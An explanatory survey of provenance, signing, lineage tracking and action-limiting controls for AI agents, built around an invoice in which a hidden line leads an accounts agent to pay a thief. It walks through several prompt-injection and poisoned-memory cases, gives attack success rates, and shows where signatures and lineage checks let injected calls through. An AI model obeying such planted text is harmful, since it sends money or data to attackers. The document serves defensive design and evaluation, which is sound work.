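Signing an estimate doesn't make it more accurate. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a protected record can still contain a wrong inferred link. It would therefore be sensible to store observed and inferred links separately. If the harness already writes context records, storing the observed links takes almost no extra work. The record for the call that produced a note lists everything the model received, so the note only needs to include that record's digest. A judge's weights can then guide everyday decisions,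 while the full list remains available for payments and investigations.

### Links that a simple history check misses

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) shows why the links between tool calls also matter. It describes ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), a program that sits between an agent and its tools and builds a graph of tool calls, their results, individual fields in those results, and calls that ARM refused. ARM gives each call the lowest trust level of any data among its ancestors in the graph.

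Chinaei compared the graph with a flat check, which asks only whether a value has appeared earlier in the session's tool history. The two systems were otherwise identical, and each faced three scenarios:

- **A rewritten email.** The agent reads an untrusted email about a wire transfer, passes it through a formatting tool and sends the result to the finance department. The flat check finds the text in the formatter's output and allows it. ARM follows the links back to the email.
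- **A mixed record.** A contact record has a trusted name and an untrusted email address. The flat check accepts the address because it came from the record, while ARM labels the two fields separately.
- **A refused request.** The agent tries to read a protected password file and gets a refusal. It then sends an email saying that the file exists. No data from the file has leaked, but the refusal itself revealed something. ARM links the refusal to the next call.

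ARM blocked all three with less than a millisecond of delay, and the flat check blocked none. Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the flat check lacks, so the result doesn't indicate how often such attacks occur or how many harmless calls ARM would block. The study used no live model. Whoever installs ARM has to supply the trust labels, and ARM assumes it already has the list of data that went into each call. When a model writes a payment request in its own words, the harness still has to work out that list by one of the methods above.

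The rule for refusals is the least developed part. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block a harmless call and miss a leak that comes several calls later. Taken literally, the published algorithm also refuses the call after a refusal. It then links the new refusal to the next call, so one refusal could block the rest of a session.

More fundamentally, lineage fails whenever an attacker can break a link. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that Louck proved defenses based on content or lineage are unsound when the agent summarizes the text, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker manufactures corroboration for it. Louck instead ties authority to the text's origin in a way that later processing can't change, and reports no successful attacks. This is compatible with MemLineage's guarantee, which holds only while every link stays above the threshold. This gives companies a reason not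 to approve a payment based on a judge's weights alone.

### Handing work to another agent or company

A message between agents can lose its origin in the same way as a memory. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a confidentiality agreement that covers the name "Project Titan". One agent writes "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication". In the next version, this becomes an authentication issue in a "flagship project", and in the last, only "Improved login security". A filter that searches for the project's name finds nothing in the last version, although the information came from the protected project. The paper calls this "semantic laundering", though Romanchuk and Bondar use that term in a different sense.

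The origin therefore has to travel outside the text that models rewrite. When the mail agent reports to the payments agent, its harness could attach a record like this:

```
message:            sha256: 5e77...
from:               mail agent
context record:     sha256: 18c4...
outside sources:    invoice.pdf, received by email, sha256: 7b1e...
parents chosen by:  everything in context
signature:          [mail harness's key]
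```

The receiving harness would verify the signature, copy the outside sources into its own context record, and attach them to anything its agent writes from the message. The models shouldn't handle this record themselves, because they might leave out a source or invent one.

Within one company, this requires a common format and a shared list of keys. Between companies, the sender may not want to reveal its file names and sources, and the receiver can't tell whether the sender's list of sources is complete. *MemLineage* treats messages from agents on machines outside the company's control as external, whatever the sender says about them. This default is sensible because a missing origin then lowers trust instead of raising it. The sender's signed list could still help in a later dispute.

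Companies should tell each other where an item came from rather than what trust level they gave it, because trust levels don't translate well between systems. MemLineage has four levels and ARM has five, including a separate one for tool descriptions, which is the least trusted. A careless conversion could raise an item's trust level. Trust also depends on whose system it is. A supplier may reasonably trust a message from its own staff, but the invoice company shouldn't change bank details because the supplier labeled that message "trusted". An origin such as "received by email from the supplier" is a fact that each company can judge under its own rules.

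Handoffs also make mistakes harder to undo. If the invoice company discovers the fraud after its agent has passed the new bank details to an outside accountant's agent, it can send the accountant the invoice's digest. But the accountant can find the affected notes only if its own system recorded which notes came from that invoice. *Ask, Forget, Repair* reports the same limit within a single agent, where withdrawing a bad source worked only if the agent had kept the provenance when it took notes.

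Tracking lineage between companies is still mostly a research problem. MemLineage keeps its log on one machine, and its developers haven't evaluated a version for several machines. Chinaei studied a single agent and suggests signed delegations and a shared ordering of events as possible extensions. Wang and colleagues list lineage across agents as an open problem. They found that even within one agent, tracking comes mainly from security tools outside the memory system and doesn't last beyond the session. For now, a company that receives a summary from another company's agent can ask for the original document, record its digest, and have its own agent read the document before making a payment.

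## Deciding what an agent may do with content of unknown origin

An attestation, or the lack of one, changes what an agent does only if something checks it and has a rule for what to do next. In the context record for the invoice payment, the harness wrote "none" as the evidence for the invoice text and then sent the request. The record was accurate, but the payment went through because no software acted on that entry.

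The harness can refuse an item that fails its check, but most documents were never signed, so they need a separate rule. As with unsigned agent cards, a lenient rule gives an attacker a reason to remove signatures. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that records which servers have presented valid credentials and warns the user if one of them later connects without any.

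For an item that nobody has signed, a company can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | The agent loses useful material along with harmful material | System prompts, skills and tool definitions |
| Admit it with a label | The model may ignore the label | Summaries and answers, where the agent can't act |
| Admit it but restrict later actions | Legitimate tasks may stop partway | Agents that read mail or web pages and also have powerful tools |
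| Ask a person | Delay, and attention that fades with repetition | Rare decisions with large consequences |

### What each policy costs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on code repositories, already removes any content below a chosen trust level before the agent sees it, as GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains. The levels depend on the author's role in the project and on maintainers' endorsements, not on signatures. Setting the minimum to "approved" keeps out a stranger's prompt injection, but it also keeps out a stranger's useful bug report unless a maintainer endorses it. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so a stranger's text would pass the filter if an employee pasted it there.

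Labels keep the material available, but their effect depends on the model. *Ask, Forget, Repair* tested planted memories with labels that were shown to the model but not enforced by the software. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on four models, 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama. In all 990 cases where a trusted and an untrusted entry were both visible, the model chose the trusted one. The failures came when there was no trusted entry. An accounts agent could be in that position with any new supplier, because the first invoice may be its only source for the bank details.

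Restricting an agent's later actions doesn't depend on the model respecting a label. MemLineage's gate works this way for memories, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental feature that does the same for everything an agent reads. Each item has one label for trust and another for confidentiality. Before a tool runs, the software finds the most restrictive label of each kind among everything the model has read so far and checks whether the tool is allowed to run with them. An agent that has read a stranger's email can still summarize it, but can't use a tool that requires trusted context.

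The drawback is that distrust spreads, as it does through summaries, so an accounts agent that read its mail first could then make no payments. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines the same effect for sensitive information, under the name "label creep". FIDES also has the opposite weakness, because it treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgot to label the tool.

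*APPA* (2026) is one of several designs that try to limit the loss. It lets an agent open a temporary branch, read the untrusted material there, and return only a result in a fixed format, so the main task keeps its original labels. In tests, its utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. A fixed format keeps out free text, but it can still let through a malicious value, such as a thief's account number in a field for account numbers.

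*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that lets less trusted sources inform an answer, while ordinary code chooses any action using only trusted inputs. Shkolnikov proves that the restriction on actions holds, but could only measure how well the answers resist injected text. Gemma 4 26B resisted 27% of attacks without the system and 94% with it, or 87% when the attackers adapted to the system. The quality of ordinary answers fell by about 4%.

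However, some tasks require an agent to act on outside text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of following external documentation, and paying an invoice is another. Finer-grained permissions can help. *ZitPit* (2026), a design for checking software that agents download, makes separate decisions about fetching a package, unpacking it, building it in quarantine, testing it without access to secrets, and running it on a protected machine. Similarly, the company paying the invoice could let its agent read an unsigned invoice and draft a payment, but not send the money.

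Someone then has to approve the draft, but users accept 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the study in support of its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely.

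Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. The invoice company could therefore ask an employee for approval once per batch of payments and show what is unusual, such as "This account differs from the one on file, and the invoice has no known origin." An employee who only rereads the invoice could still approve the payment, so the company's procedure should require a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

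### The dispute over refusing everything unsigned

The case for a strict rule begins with instructions. Keyfactor's *what is prompt signing* describes a prompt as a program written in natural language and argues that it needs the same trust as executable code. Windows, for example, checks a program's signature before asking the user whether to let it change the computer. Few people would object to checking the signatures of system prompts and skills, which a harness can do when it loads them.

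If a model can mistake any sentence for an instruction, any unsigned document may act as an unsigned program, so the rule should extend to documents. Bondar's WCA applies roughly this rule at its highest level, which bars external data from the context unless it has a valid certificate.

The usual objection to refusing all content of unknown origin is that the agent couldn't read most of the web or ordinary email. Encryption Consulting, which like Keyfactor is in the signing business, calls retrieved data "untrusted by definition" and recommends separating it from instructions rather than relying on signatures to make it safe.

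A strict rule also keeps out fewer attackers than it seems to. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using a standard called DKIM, but the signature identifies only the sending domain. A thief can register a domain that resembles the supplier's and sign the fake invoice correctly. The rule is even weaker if the company's own software may supply the missing signature. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* lists data integrity, meaning that nobody alters a message in transit, among the principles for communication between agents. A company's search tool could meet that requirement by signing a page that a stranger wrote.

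Maloyan and Namiot come closest to measuring how much a strict policy reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. They tested agents connected to several MCP servers, one of which an attacker controlled. Blocking all data flow between servers cut successful attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but also cut completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user about each flow instead cut successful attacks to 31.7% and completed tasks to 87.4%. These numbers don't transfer directly to unsigned content, because the study tested flow between servers and used models from 2024.

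AttestMCP lets users choose how it handles unsigned servers. Permissive mode accepts them with a warning, prompt mode asks for confirmation, and strict mode rejects them. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain unsigned, users will choose permissive mode and lose the benefit. For the same reason, the invoice company would do better to require signatures for instructions and tools, where it can get them, and to control what the agent does after it reads any other content.

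### Permissions that can only shrink

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) describes a design that ties an agent's permissions to the user's original request. When an employee types "Prepare this week's payments", the agent signs the request together with a policy listing what the task may and may not touch. As the agent works, it writes further prompts for itself and its tools, such as "Pay invoice 0417". Each of these "authenticated prompts" contains the text, identifier and signature of both the prompt it came from and the original request. A checker can therefore see what the user asked for, even after many steps.

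Each new prompt gets a policy computed from three others: its parent's, the tool's and the organization's. A resource stays on the allowed list only if all three allow it, and goes on the denied list if any of them denies it. For numerical limits, the strictest applies. With A for allowed and D for denied resources,

A(new) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organization),

D(new) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organization).

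For the prompt "Pay invoice 0417", the calculation might be:

| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Invoices, supplier records, payments, changes to bank details | Payroll | $50,000 |
| Payment tool | Supplier records, payments, changes to bank details | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Company | Invoices, supplier records, payments, payroll | Changes to bank details | $25,000 |
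| **New prompt** | **Supplier records, payments** | **Payroll, changes to bank details** | **$25,000** |

If the hidden line in the invoice leads the model to try to change the supplier's bank details, the tool blocks the change. No later prompt in the chain can restore that permission, because an intersection never adds anything to the allowed list. But the agent could still send $18,000 to the account printed on the invoice, since none of the three policies restricts where a payment may go.

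The guarantee also depends on checking the inheritance at every step. In the published checking algorithm, the software verifies the caller's signature, reads the inherited policy from the request and combines it with the tool's and the organization's policies, but it doesn't compare the inherited policy with the parent's. A compromised agent with a valid key could therefore submit a more permissive policy than it inherited, and only the tool's and the organization's policies would limit it.

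The second part of the design, "authenticated context", protects the agent's stored history and intermediate results. Rajagopalan and Rao distinguish this from the model's context window. After each tool call, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ + signature on the call + result).

If an attacker edits the stored history to add "User has admin role", the chain no longer matches. Each history belongs to one user or agent, so no other user or agent can write to it. Each call includes a sequence number to prevent replays of old requests.

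A poisoned document enters the context without breaking the chain. When the agent makes an authorized call to read an invoice with a hidden line, the tool returns all of the text and the software adds it to the chain. Every later check succeeds because the invoice arrived through an authorized call and nobody has changed the history since. The chain can detect text that someone inserts outside such a call.

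The history can also store attestations that particular steps have taken place, and a tool can refuse to run without them. This would be more useful against this attack, since the company could require an attestation of "bank details confirmed by phone" before any payment to a new account.

### The claim of 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. The categories are injected instructions, disguised wording, gradual drift from the user's intent, poisoned context, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replayed requests. They describe the six as exhaustive and give a representative attack for each. But they don't state how many attacks or legitimate tasks they tested, so the detection and false-alarm rates could rest on very few cases. They promise the full evaluation in appendices if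 the paper is accepted.

The examples also show that the policy often provides protection that the paper credits to cryptography. The paper lists signature verification as the defense against injected instructions. But if a document leads the model to search for passwords, the agent writes the new prompt and signs it with its own valid key, so the signature passes verification. A rule that denies access to passwords stops the search. For gradual drift, the listed defense is an optional program that scores how far a prompt has moved from the original request. The program may use a language model, and Rajagopalan and Rao call this layer advisory, so it can't support a mathematical guarantee.

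In one worked example, the policy seems not to block the read it is meant to block. The agent tries to read cred.txt, and the policy denies file names that match \*credential\*. Under ordinary wildcard rules, cred.txt doesn't match because it doesn't contain the whole word "credential". A narrow enough list of allowed files could still stop the agent. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge the general problem and name policy writing as the design's biggest limitation.

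### A valid signature on an injected call

AttestMCP is a clearer case of what signing an agent's calls can't do. A later version appears in Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis. Each tool call has the signature

HMAC(session key, session + tool + H(arguments)).

If the hidden line causes the model to call make_payment with the thief's account number, the signature is still valid, because the call leaves through the same client as any other and that client holds the session key. Maloyan states that the signature confirms where a call came from and that nobody altered it, but not whether the user wanted it. The signature does stop a compromised MCP server from forging a call in the client's name, since the server doesn't have the key.

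The injected call has to fail for another reason. AttestMCP keeps a table of the tools and arguments that a session may use, and the software fixes this table before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the accounts agent, an entry might be:

```
session:            weekly payments
tool:               make_payment
allowed recipient:  accounts on file when the session began
allowed amount:     up to $25,000
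```

The payment to the thief's account now fails, whatever the model has read. The agent also can't pay a new supplier until someone starts a session with a different table. If the thief has already changed the account on file, the payment passes both checks, so changes to supplier records need equally narrow limits.

Maloyan and Namiot found that the earlier version of AttestMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. They attribute most of the remaining successes to instructions in content that the agent retrieved legitimately. Achieving this reduction may leave more tasks unfinished than the paper suggests. By default, AttestMCP prompts the user about data flow between servers, and 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded under that setting. Yet the final evaluation reports 8.7% for these attacks, the same rate as when all such flow was blocked, and blocking it left more than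 a third of tasks unfinished. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read each prompt carefully.

### Keeping the checks connected

A company with a provenance tracker, a policy gateway and signed payment requests may still lose money if an attacker changes a payment between one check and the next. Suppose the gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and another program then looks up the merchant's account number. If that program is compromised, it can insert the attacker's account number and sign the result. The payment service would accept the request because the signature is valid and the tool is permitted.

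Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, designed a system in September to close such gaps. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the model and checks the path from the user's request to the final action:

1. A trusted issuer signs a grant that states who wants the task done, which tools it may use and within what limits.
2. A signed list gives the source of each field in the proposed action, such as the amount and the recipient.
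3. If a protected field comes from an untrusted source, it needs a "typed release", a signed permission to use that exact value in that field for that task.
4. Each program that handles the request signs what it received and what it passed on. If it changed a protected field, it needs independent evidence for the change, such as a trusted directory's signed statement of merchant 9's account.
5. A verifier checks everything and issues a permit that works once. The payment service checks the permit again just before paying.

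The typed release lets an invoice supply an amount without otherwise influencing the payment, which deals with the problem that stopped the accounts agent under stricter rules. In one example, the release covers a specific amount of at most $200, although the grant allows up to $10,000. A release for $150 contains the digest of that value, so it can't be reused for $160.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, for 2,560 attacks in total. They compared CONTINUITY with simpler combinations of controls:

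| Controls | Attacks that caused harm | Legitimate tasks completed | Unclear tasks sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Provenance check at the gateway | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Gateway policy and a permit for the final action | 65.6% | 100% | 100% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The full process took a median of about 7 milliseconds. The zero shows that the program enforces its own rules, but Zheng and Yang stress that it isn't an estimate of real-world safety. They designed the faults along with the system, ran no language model, and changed little besides names and values within each set of 20. The comparison shows that a signed final action isn't enough if nobody checks how it came about.

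Of the 700 legitimate tasks that CONTINUITY completed, 400 needed no release and 300 came with one already signed. Another 200 plausible tasks used an outside value without a release, and the system stopped them all and referred them to a person. The invoice company's suppliers don't issue typed releases, so at first the system would stop all the company's invoices too, and employees would again spend all day approving prompts.

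The company could avoid much of this by writing its own validator, which would sign a release when an invoice's amount matches a purchase order and its account matches the one on file. Only mismatches would go to an employee. The validator would need careful testing, because CONTINUITY accepts whatever a trusted validator signs. If the validator only confirmed that the software had read the account number correctly from the invoice, the thief's number would get a valid release.

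## Choosing who signs, where records are kept and how long

Suppose the invoice company claims the stolen payment from its insurer. The insurer asks for evidence that an outsider caused the loss, and the company sends its signed log of context records. Every signature is valid and the hash chain is unbroken, but the company controls both the key and the log. It could have left out a call in which an employee told the agent to ignore the new account number, shown its bank a different log, or signed a record on the day of the payment that gave a false origin for the invoice. None of this would invalidate a signature, so the insurer needs evidence that the company couldn't have produced alone.

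### Where to keep the signing key

| Key holder | Who could sign a false record | What the signer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anyone who takes over the harness, sometimes a tool on the same machine, and the company's administrators | Every item, its origin and what the harness left out |
| Separate gateway | Anyone who takes over the gateway, and its administrators | Requests and results that pass through it |
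| Secure hardware | Anyone who breaks the hardware or feeds false data to the approved code | Whatever the code inside receives |
| Independent witness | The witness | Usually only a digest and when it arrived |

Moving the signing key out of the harness makes forgery harder, but the signer then has less information about the context. For example, only the harness can record that it cut off the last 1,150 bytes of the invoice. In a sensible arrangement, the harness signs the context record, the gateway signs the digest of the request it forwards, and a witness outside the company signs the log's latest digest at regular intervals. If one administrator controls the harness and the gateway, an outsider should count their two signatures as one.

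The witness receives only a 32-byte digest each hour, or 768 bytes a day, and never has to read an invoice. The company could still rewrite records made since the last digest, so it should send a new one immediately after a large payment.

### What a transparency log reveals

A transparency log lets outsiders check that old entries haven't changed without reading them all again. Suppose a log has four entries on Monday, with the Merkle root R₄, and eight entries on Tuesday. The new root is

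R₈ = H(R₄ + N),

where N is the digest that covers the four new entries. An auditor who saved R₄ needs only N to check that Tuesday's log still contains Monday's entries. If the operator had changed one of them, that half of the tree would have a different digest and the calculation wouldn't give R₈. Other sizes usually need a few more digests.

The operator can still maintain two logs and show one to the insurer and the other to the bank. Each log would pass this check, and the insurer and the bank would discover the fraud only if they compared roots. A witness can do this for them by signing a new root only if it extends the last one it signed. The insurer and the bank then refuse any root without the witness's signature.

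If the harness never submits the record of the payment call, the log can't reveal the omission, and all its proofs are still valid. Numbering the records helps reveal a later deletion, but not a call that the harness never numbered. A payment tool that already refuses requests without a valid context record can also require that the record be in the log. The insurer can compare the log with the bank statement. If the statement lists 212 payments and the log has records for only 211, one is missing. The insurer can't check reads of a customer's file this way, because no outside source counts them.

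A log also preserves false records as faithfully as true ones. It still helps against a dishonest company, which would have to commit to its story before it knew what evidence would turn up. That benefit depends on the company submitting records promptly. A record that it registered a month after the payment, when the dispute had already begun, deserves much less weight.

### The SCITT architecture

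SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the IETF's general design for such logs, and became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe an issuer that signs statements, a transparency service that logs them, and relying parties that check them. For a context record, registration would work like this:

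1. The harness signs a statement that names its issuer and its subject, such as "payment 0417".
2. The transparency service authenticates the sender and verifies the signature.
3. The service applies its registration policy, which might accept only certain issuers.
4. The service adds the statement to its log.
5. The service returns a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but "log receipt" avoids confusion with the receipt for a tool call. The insurer can verify a log receipt offline if it has the service's public key.

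The service must also register its policy and its list of trusted keys in the log. An auditor can therefore repeat each check under the rules that applied at the time, and the operator can't loosen those rules without leaving a record. The service doesn't have to read the statement's content, which can be encrypted or replaced by a digest. If an investigation shows that a registered record gave the wrong origin for the invoice, the company adds a correction under the same subject, and the original stays in the log.

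Some of the protection depends on how people use the design. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can withhold statements, and advise relying parties to accept only statements with a log receipt from a service they trust. Statements may be logged in a different order from the one in which they were signed, so each context record still needs the digest of the previous one. Services must support proofs that an entry is in the log, but proofs that a newer log extends an older one are optional. Without them, an auditor has to check the whole log again. A company that runs its own service has to give outsiders access to the log, or they can't rule out that it keeps a second version.

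If someone steals the service's key, the service can roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new log receipts from there. This also removes legitimate statements registered after that point, so the company should keep copies and register them again. The company can reduce the risk by registering each statement with two services.

The standard doesn't define a format for agent records. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists 39 related documents, including a draft on receipts for agent sessions. The programming interface for SCITT services was still being edited.

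### Adding permission and memory to an agent's record

One proposed format for SCITT is the Agent Action Capsule, a signed record of what an agent did. It also covers actions that software blocked or that failed, so a log of capsules isn't limited to successes. A capsule doesn't explain who permitted the action or why the agent thought it should act. In July 2026, Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, proposed adding both. For the stolen payment, the main fields might be:

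```
action:                payment 0417, executed
authorization:         [reference to the permission for this payment]
memory chain root:     sha256: 9d14...
quarantine attested:   true
ledger mode:           anchored
```

The memory chain root is a digest of the agent's memory up to a certain entry. "Quarantine attested" is the company's claim that the decision didn't rely on memories from untrusted sources. If the agent relied on the note "Supplier's new bank details approved", which came from an email, the claim is false. A verifier can discover this by retrieving the origins of the memories the agent relied on and comparing them with the claim. Rampalli warns that tamper-evidence is not honesty, and treats the claim as evidence only after this check.

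"Anchored" means a transparency service has registered the capsule and somebody has verified the log receipt. Rampalli keeps this separate from the status of the memory chain, because a company could register every capsule with an outside service and keep the memory records to itself.

The design has practical weaknesses. A program that supports only the basic capsule format ignores the new fields and accepts the capsule even if those fields are false. The memory check needs the company's records, so it becomes impossible once the company deletes them. The authorization proof comes from a companion draft that uses symmetric keys, so an insurer that can check a proof could also create one. The new fields cover memory but not documents the agent read directly, so the company would need to register its context records as well. Rampalli's draft is a first version that expires on 6 January 2027,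 and it builds on other drafts that are also unfinished.

### What the model provider can confirm

A harness can record what it sent, but not what a gateway or the provider changed before the model received it. Some services don't run the model they advertise. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) reports that an audit of 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models found that 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed an identity check.

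AEX (Attestation EXtension), from March 2026, would have the provider sign a link between a request and its answer. The harness asks for an attestation and includes a nonce. The provider computes

request digest = H(covered fields + list of covered fields + nonce),

computes a second digest from its answer, signs both and attaches the result to the answer. The harness then recomputes the digests and checks the signature. It can also mark the attestation as required, so that a provider that can't supply one has to return an error.

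The harness chooses which fields the digest covers. If it chose only the model name and the messages, someone could add a tool definition without changing the digest, so for a payment it should cover the whole request. Even then, the digest won't match the request digest in the company's context record, because AEX puts the request in a standard form and adds the nonce before hashing. The harness therefore needs to save both digests, the nonce and the list of covered fields.

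Models often send their answers in pieces. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is

c₀ = H(request digest + effective request digest),

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ + H(i + pieceᵢ)).

The provider signs the last value in the chain. If someone removed the end of an answer, such as a warning that the supplier's account had changed, the chain would no longer match the signed value.

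The "effective request" is the request after any rewriting that the provider is willing to acknowledge. Each program that rewrites the request signs digests of it before and after the change, so a verifier can follow the chain from the company's request to the final one. The company may receive only a digest of the final text. Guan states that AEX can't prove the absence of hidden prompts, identify the exact model or show that an answer is true. It also can't help if the signer lies. AEX could still make the provider the second witness that an outsider needs to check a context record for omissions.

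Guan's prototype passed all 60 automated tests, and checking an attestation took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated model, so they show that the protocol works but not that a commercial provider would adopt it. A gateway can also sign AEX attestations without the provider's help, but then nobody confirms what happens after the request leaves the gateway.

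Commercial providers sign less than this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September review of ways to govern AI systems in use, compares Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning. Google signs reasoning and tool calls, and its service rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls without signing them, and Amazon keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls.

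Anthropic's and Google's signatures let each provider recognize its own earlier output when a harness sends it back. An insurer can't verify the signatures independently, and they don't identify what else was in the context. The harness should still save them unaltered, because the provider might agree to check them in a dispute. None of the four vendors offers a certificate for each answer or cryptographic proof of where retrieved documents came from, although all four can log retrieved sources or return citations.

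Ansari rates signed tool calls as "currently deployable", but only for signatures that the provider itself can check. A second reviewer, who independently rated seven of the review's 20 mechanisms, was more cautious about signed tool calls. Ansari expects it to take roughly five to ten years of research to produce certificates that tie each answer to its input, the exact model and secure hardware. AEX could arrive sooner because it leaves out the model and the hardware, so the main obstacle is probably that providers have little reason to offer it.

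### Signatures that have to last for years

An insurer may check a signature long after the signer's certificate has expired. Sigstore's certificates last ten minutes, so a verifier relies on a timestamp or log entry to confirm that the signature was made within that time. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard disclosed a flaw in this part of Sigstore that could give someone with one stolen token permanent signing access.

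Chainguard found the flaw with its own AI-driven testing product and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The cryptographic component and the timestamp design each worked alone but failed in combination, so testing them separately would have missed the flaw. A company that relies on Sigstore should install the fixed versions wherever it verifies signatures and recheck important records that the old versions accepted.

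An earlier flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, also involved a failure to check that valid parts belonged together. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, versions before 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 could accept a file whose log entry was about something else. A program that checks context records should therefore confirm that the log receipt refers to the same digest, signature and key as the record.

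For long-term use, the company should save the certificates, public keys, timestamps and log receipts with each record. Guan recommends that signers keep old public keys online while their attestations are still in use, but a provider could close or change its web address before a lawsuit ends. A saved key is more convincing if an outside log registered it while the provider was still publishing it.

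### Digests of private text

Plain digests can expose guessable items such as account numbers, and long documents aren't always safe either. A competitor with a copy of a supplier's contract could compute its digest, find it in a public log and learn that the company's agent had read the contract. Identical texts also have identical digests, so an outsider could notice that a message recurs without knowing what it says.

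A salt prevents this. The harness generates a random value for each item and computes

d = H(salt + text).

With a salt of 16 random bytes, testing a guess means trying up to 2¹²⁸ salts, which isn't feasible. The company keeps the salt with the text and gives both to an auditor who needs to check the item. Each item needs its own salt. Otherwise, an auditor who received the salt for one harmless item could use it to test guesses about the others.

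| Method | Main benefit | Main cost | After the company deletes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted digests | People who read the log can't test guesses | The digests don't match plain ones in other attestations | Nobody can test a guess if the salt is gone too |
| Encryption | A stolen copy of the stored text is unreadable | Losing the key destroys the evidence | Deleting every copy of the key makes backups unreadable as well |
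| Restricted access | The records stay simple to use and compare | Administrators can still read everything | Anyone who obtains a plain digest can still test guesses |

These methods work best together. The company can use plain digests for skills and tool definitions, which it has to compare with approved versions, and salted ones for invoices and messages. It can encrypt the saved text under a separate key for each supplier. Putting encrypted personal data in a permanent public log is riskier, because the company can't withdraw the data if the key leaks. Registering one digest for each hour's records keeps that data out of the log and hides how many payments the company makes.

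Access to restricted records also needs to be recorded. Birkholz and colleagues point out in the February version of their draft on agent conversations that prompts, reasoning and tool results may contain confidential or personal data, and that requests from authorities call for an audit of who accessed the logs.

If the company deletes the invoice text after a year and keeps its plain digest, nobody can recover the hidden line from the digest. The digest can only confirm or rule out a copy from somewhere else, such as the supplier's mail archive, and a salted digest can't do that once the salt is gone. The company should register each deletion with its date, the rule that required it and the person who approved it, so that an auditor can distinguish routine deletion from a cover-up. It also has to stop routine deletion of any record that is part of a dispute.

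### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides whether a person gets a loan could be. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organization that uses it.

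Article 12, *Record-keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor how deployers operate it. The article specifies what log entries must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

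Article 19, *Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records required by financial services law. Because the duty covers only logs under each party's control, an agent's records may be split, with the deployer holding the harness's logs and the model's developer holding the rest.

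These articles don't require digital signatures, hash chains, a transparency log or a copy of the full context, so a company could satisfy them with an ordinary log that would do little to convince an insurer. Birkholz and colleagues link their signed records to Article 19, which covers keeping logs, not signing them. Their table of rules on tamper protection includes standards for payment cards and US government cloud services, but not the AI Act.

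The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 24 July 2026, changed when they start. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Six months may be too short, since a company might not discover a fraudulent payment until its annual audit. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months, which matches the minimum in the payment card standard. For US government cloud services, they list 12 months of readily available logs followed by 18 months in slower storage.

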